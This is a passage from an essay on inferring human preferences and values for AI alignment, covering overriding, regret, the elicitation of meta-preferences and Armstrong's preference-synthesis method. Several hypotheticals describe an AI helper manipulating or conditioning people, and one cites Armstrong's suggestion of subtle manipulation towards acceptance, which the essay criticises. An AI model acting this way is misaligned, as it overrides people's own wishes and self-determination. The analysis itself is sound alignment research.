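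This last step is a conjecture and open to objection. Human behaviour may come from something like goals and planning, so the sensible description might also be the shortest. The mirror image would then be slightly longer, and a strict preference for simplicity would rule it out. The argument also seems to apply to physics, where "whatever happens, happens" is a short law once we have a full list of events, yet simplicity still appears to help physicists. But physicists can be content with a theory that predicts well. Someone who wants to help Ruth also needs to know which part of the theory represents her preferences, and predictions can't settle that because the descriptions in the table all make the same ones.

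People routinely judge what others want, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, that people make fairly good use of limited time and attention. Someone who rents the first decent flat they see probably wants a good flat and has little time to look. It is hard to see how limited attention could lead anyone to aim for the worst flat, so this assumption counts against the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas but thought them extremely difficult to apply, and objected that they treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

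### Submitting to a threat

When Ruth's employer threatens to dismiss her, she stops eating meat at work. There are again several ways to explain this:

- She still wants meat, but she wants her job more.
- The threat has changed what she wants, and she now prefers to go without.
- The threat has frightened her into obeying automatically, although she would do better by her own values if she refused.

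In the last case, Armstrong and Mindermann would say that the employer has *overridden* her reward function. They discuss overriding mainly for influences that act directly on behaviour, such as propaganda, drugs or forced brain surgery. For an ordinary threat, the first explanation is usually the most plausible. Ruth prefers to submit, given the threat, but it doesn't follow that she is content to be threatened. Her employer chose whether to threaten her, and she could choose only between lentils and dismissal. If submission scores 5 and dismissal 0, a life without the threat could score 6 or 600, and she would behave the same way.

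She might later reveal something about that score by taking a worse-paid job to get away from her employer. But we would still have to separate her dislike of threats from her dislike of lentils. Kanwal and Tran argue similarly in *Constructive Alignment* that if we look only at whether an AI system satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell whether it respects them or has shaped what they want.

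Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect overriding by measuring *regret*, the gap between how well a person could do by their reward function and how well they actually do. If Ruth could score 10 but scores 3 because her employer pressures her, her regret is 7. This is a reasonable definition if we know her reward function. But under the second explanation, she is doing exactly what she wants, so her regret is zero. We can't use regret to choose between the explanations, because we have to choose one before we can calculate regret.

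The definition also has no natural baseline, so a helper that fails to make an irrational person perfectly rational counts as overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the definition doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

Uncertainty about what someone wants can even give a helper a reason to override them. Suppose a helper is 99% sure that Ruth's present wishes are her real ones, and that leaving her alone scores 10 in any case. It could instead condition her to want something very easy to provide. This would score 8 by her present wishes, but 300 if the new desire turned out to be what she really wanted under those conditions. The expected score for conditioning her is

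0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 300 = 10.92,

so the helper should condition her. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward outweighs a tiny probability. The helper can make the problem worse by choosing whichever new desire has the highest score.

### Wishes that behaviour rarely shows

Wishes about one's own values are harder to infer than a taste for meat because people seldom get to act on them. For example, no one can buy a pill that removes generosity. Giang, who wishes he valued seriousness a little less, may spend every evening just as he would without that wish.

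Even a clear choice about one's values has several explanations. Someone who refuses the pill may have only the instrumental reason, may want to remain a generous person, or may be making a mistake by their own standards because of a bias against change. Offering a trust that continues their donations would help identify the first kind of person, but the other two might both still refuse. Their reluctance belongs in the reward function if we regard it as a value and in the planner if we regard it as an error, and philosophers who discuss status quo bias disagree about which it is. Assuming that people use their limited attention well doesn't settle the question, because sticking to familiar values could be a sensible way to save effort or something a person cares about.

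### Asking people

People's answers about what they want to value are a kind of behaviour too, so although asking seems easier, we still need to assume that people usually understand the question and mean what they say. This assumption is reasonable when the question is about coffee or tea, but less reliable when it is about a person's own character.

How we ask people about their values affects their answers. Armstrong's religious believer, for example, may say no to "Do you want to doubt?" and yes to "Do you want to learn the truth?" Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions affects how people assess their values. They also describe an experiment in which researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. We can't simply let people decide which of their preferences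 are mistakes, because that judgement depends on what they have just heard.

Some effects of wording are easy to reduce. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks which of two outcomes is better, then asks again with their order swapped and averages the answers. If somebody chooses an outcome 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%. This works because the order of the options is irrelevant. Averaging the believer's answers about doubt and truth would make little sense, since each question draws attention to something they care about. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) says that asking people to choose between options in pairs and asking them to rank a whole list are very unlikely to give the same results.

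People may also have no settled preference to infer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a project that helped people describe the feeds they wanted, users often formed their preferences while answering. Suggestions helped them notice possibilities they hadn't considered, but also shaped what they asked for. People sometimes answered questions they had no strong views about, and a system could give these answers too much weight. The paper recommends letting people mark an answer as tentative or say they aren't sure. This would be even more useful for questions about future values, though it reduces the influence of suggestions only if people notice that their views are tentative.

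*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) comes closer to measuring a preference about one's preferences, by studying how people like a system to ask them what they want. Three participants used its interface for six or seven sessions over three to four days. Several of their preferences about being asked settled by the second session, but a setting called fidelity changed in the fifth session for one participant and the seventh for another. The researchers used each person's first three sessions to predict the later ones. A participant's own history was not much better than everyone's combined history at predicting whether they would act on the interface's marks. The average squared errors were 0.25, 0.16 and 0.26, and always guessing 50% would score 0.25. It was more useful for predicting how people felt. One participant's later ratings averaged −0.40, while their own history predicted −0.50 and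 the combined history predicted +0.10.

With three participants, these results are only suggestive, but they support asking people how they feel about being questioned as well as recording whether they respond. However, someone with firm views about how often a system should ask them questions may have no view about which values they want to have in ten years.

*ResponseRank* (2025) uses the term "second-order preference" for something else, a ranking of comparisons by strength. If someone prefers coffee to tea more strongly than they prefer tea to water, then

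*u*(coffee) − *u*(tea) > *u*(tea) − *u*(water).

Under certain assumptions, enough rankings of this kind determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. The method treats a faster choice as a stronger preference. This could help weigh one wish against another, but speed is a doubtful measure of the strength of wishes about oneself. The believer may reject doubt instantly out of habit and take a long time over a question that matters more.

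### Asking about distant situations

Many important questions about later values concern circumstances the person has never been in. Armstrong gives the example of a rich person who says they would save rather than spend if they were poor, but who would in fact spend. If they became poor, following their earlier answer would impose a rich person's priorities on someone who no longer has them, and they might come to resent their earlier self for it.

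The preferences they would actually have when poor are also hard to use, because they might depend on whether the person lost their money through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. An AI system that can influence which of these happens can also influence which preferences it will later have to satisfy. Simulating the person's life in poverty would avoid some of the harm, but somebody would still have to choose which cause of poverty to simulate.

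The rich person might also say that if they were poor, they would ask their personal accountant for advice. Armstrong would discard this answer because it rests on a factual mistake. He thinks we should rely on answers to short hypothetical questions that people can consider without changing much in the process. If a question takes hours to explain, the person's answer may depend on who explains it.

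He suggests avoiding some distant situations instead of trying to settle what people would want in them. Suppose we could copy people's minds into computers, but the copies were noticeably different from the originals. If we can't tell whether the copies preserve what people care about, we could decide not to make them. This caution is attractive when the alternative is acceptable. It doesn't help a prospective parent, because remaining childless for another ten years can also change a person in ways they can't predict.

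### Combining partial preferences

Since behaviour isn't enough, Armstrong's later proposal begins with how people think. He and Mindermann illustrate the idea with Alice, who has a strong poker hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. If she wants money, she calls because she thinks her hand is better. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she calls because his confidence convinces her that his hand is better. Her reward functions in the two cases are opposites. We could tell the cases apart by seeing whether she worked out the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but we would need to know which processes in her brain represented the cards.

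Armstrong starts with *partial preferences*, the judgements people make when they imagine two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. He would collect these from real situations and ordinary hypothetical ones, and exclude any that people would form only because of drugs or brain surgery. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI system would do most of this work, but people would have to give it the right assumptions and a method for combining the results.

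The basic method weights each preference by its intensity and adds them up. Meta-preferences can then change the weights. Suppose someone's wish for comfort has a weight of 6 and favours an easy job, while their concern for strangers has a weight of 4 and favours charity work. The easy job wins. But if they also wish they cared less about comfort, and this halves its weight to 3, charity work wins by 4 to 3. Armstrong admits that the strength a meta-preference needs to change the result is somewhat arbitrary.

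He treats preferences about what kind of person to be separately, and includes the believer's wish to keep believing among them. Adding these up would allow a large gain in one part of a person's identity to compensate for losing the rest. Suppose we score two possible lives for happiness, curiosity and loyalty:

| | Happiness | Curiosity | Loyalty | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
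| A life much like the present one | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| A blissful life without curiosity or loyalty | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Ranking lives by the sum of their trait scores favours the blissful life, while ranking them by their lowest score favours the present one. Armstrong proposes a *smooth minimum*, which stays close to the lowest score but rises slightly when the others improve. This fits the wish to remain oneself better than a sum does. The smooth minimum requires a common scale and a zero point for each trait, and moving a zero point can change which trait scores lowest.

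Some meta-preferences are about the method itself. For example, a person may want a simple moral system but also worry that simplifying their values would destroy something important. Armstrong wants the method to start from a fixed default that such wishes can modify only in specified ways, so that a wish for simplicity can't keep reinforcing itself. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he works through the method for a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and suspects there may be a cleaner way to combine those preferences.

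### Mistaken values and rejected ones

One objection is that the method could make people's mistakes permanent. The man whose church taught him to be ashamed of his desires has a strong and sincere meta-preference against them. Giving it full weight would remove the possibility of love from his future, and he might never get the chance to change his mind. If there are moral truths that people haven't yet discovered, a whole society could make its mistakes permanent in the same way.

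Armstrong doubts that there is a single true morality, but says that if strong evidence for one appeared, we could include it in the procedure or tell people about it. When a meta-preference is confident but ignorant, he would give more weight to the lower-level preferences. This could protect the man in the example, but someone has to classify his wish as ignorant, and his church would disagree.

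Armstrong also expects that once people can modify themselves, their values will become stable anyway. He thinks it is better to begin with an adequate set than to let values drift until they happen to settle. This is a reason to prevent careless drift, but a weak reason to choose the final values now. He accepts that his approach will be hard on people who value continual moral growth, though it could allow some change within narrow limits.

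His more general defence is that the result only has to be adequate. If people fear that a utility function will produce terrible results in extreme cases, that fear is one of the preferences that go into it. This defence is most convincing for disasters that nearly everyone would recognise, such as a world without friendship, and less so for the ashamed man, who would not regard losing his desires as a disaster.

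People may also reject the values that the procedure assigns to them. If they are shown a machine's description of their true preferences, many will reply that no machine can tell them what they want, and may change their preferences to prove it wrong. For someone contrary enough, no description would remain accurate after they had read it. Armstrong accepts that there may be no result the person would explicitly endorse. He suggests that people could agree to freeze their preferences with some guidance from the AI. He also suggests that if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people towards accepting it.

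This second suggestion conflicts with the wishes the procedure is supposed to respect. If a person strongly objects to manipulation, that objection should count heavily against manipulating them, and discovering the manipulation would give them a much better reason to rebel. It would be more consistent to let them reject the result and treat their rejection as further evidence about what they want, though the procedure would then never reach a final answer.

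### Rules instead of quantities

We could instead make non-interference a rule, so that the system chooses the policy with the highest expected reward from among those that don't change people's values without their consent. Unlike a penalty, this rule excludes a manipulative policy whatever its other benefits. The rule also applies to the system's own conduct, so it would forbid manipulating Ruth to stop two other people from being manipulated, which a penalty on all manipulation would favour.

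Such a rule requires less information about each person. An assistant doesn't need to know exactly how much Ruth values independence to avoid deceiving her. If she would rather have someone else choose her dinner, as some people in the experiments on control would, she can ask the assistant to choose. But the assistant still has to learn what she likes to eat, so it has to infer rewards from her behaviour within the limits set by the rule.

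Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose more broadly that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles instead of maximising anyone's preferences. They think a good assistant is uncertain about what a person values and doesn't assume that a preference expressed in one context holds in another. When someone faces a hard choice between lives they can't compare, the assistant helps them understand the choice without claiming to know which life is best. It allows their values to change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or drift, and avoids manipulating or restricting them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training methods already rely partly on role-based standards, because the people who compare a model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally want them.

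They also show how to remove one motive for manipulation. Suppose an assistant scores 10 for completing an easy request and 2 for a hard one, and aims for the highest total across all requests. It then has a reason to persuade people to ask for easier things. They adapt a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and let the assistant rank two histories only if the same requests come at the same times in both. The assistant would still try to do each task well but would have no preference about which tasks people set.

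We could extend this idea by treating a person's values as part of the context. An assistant could then not rank a history in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist against one in which he doesn't. It would have no incentive to convert him, but also none to avoid converting him by accident, so it would still need a rule against that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build such incomplete preferences into systems at scale.

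Their standards don't settle the hardest cases of changing values. They acknowledge that when someone's informed preferences change through drift or a transformative experience, the new preferences may be no more rational than the old ones, and that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. An instruction not to manipulate people therefore still needs a definition of manipulation. They also suggest that an assistant might dissuade an angry person from acting against their "better nature", but to do this the assistant would have to judge which of that person's values are better.

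They want the people affected to negotiate these standards, and expect them to agree more easily on rules for an assistant than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That seems likely for a rule against lying to users about their health. It is less likely in the case of the man whose church disapproves of his desires. He, his church and his friends could all accept a rule against manipulation and still disagree about whether an assistant may introduce him to the arguments against his shame.
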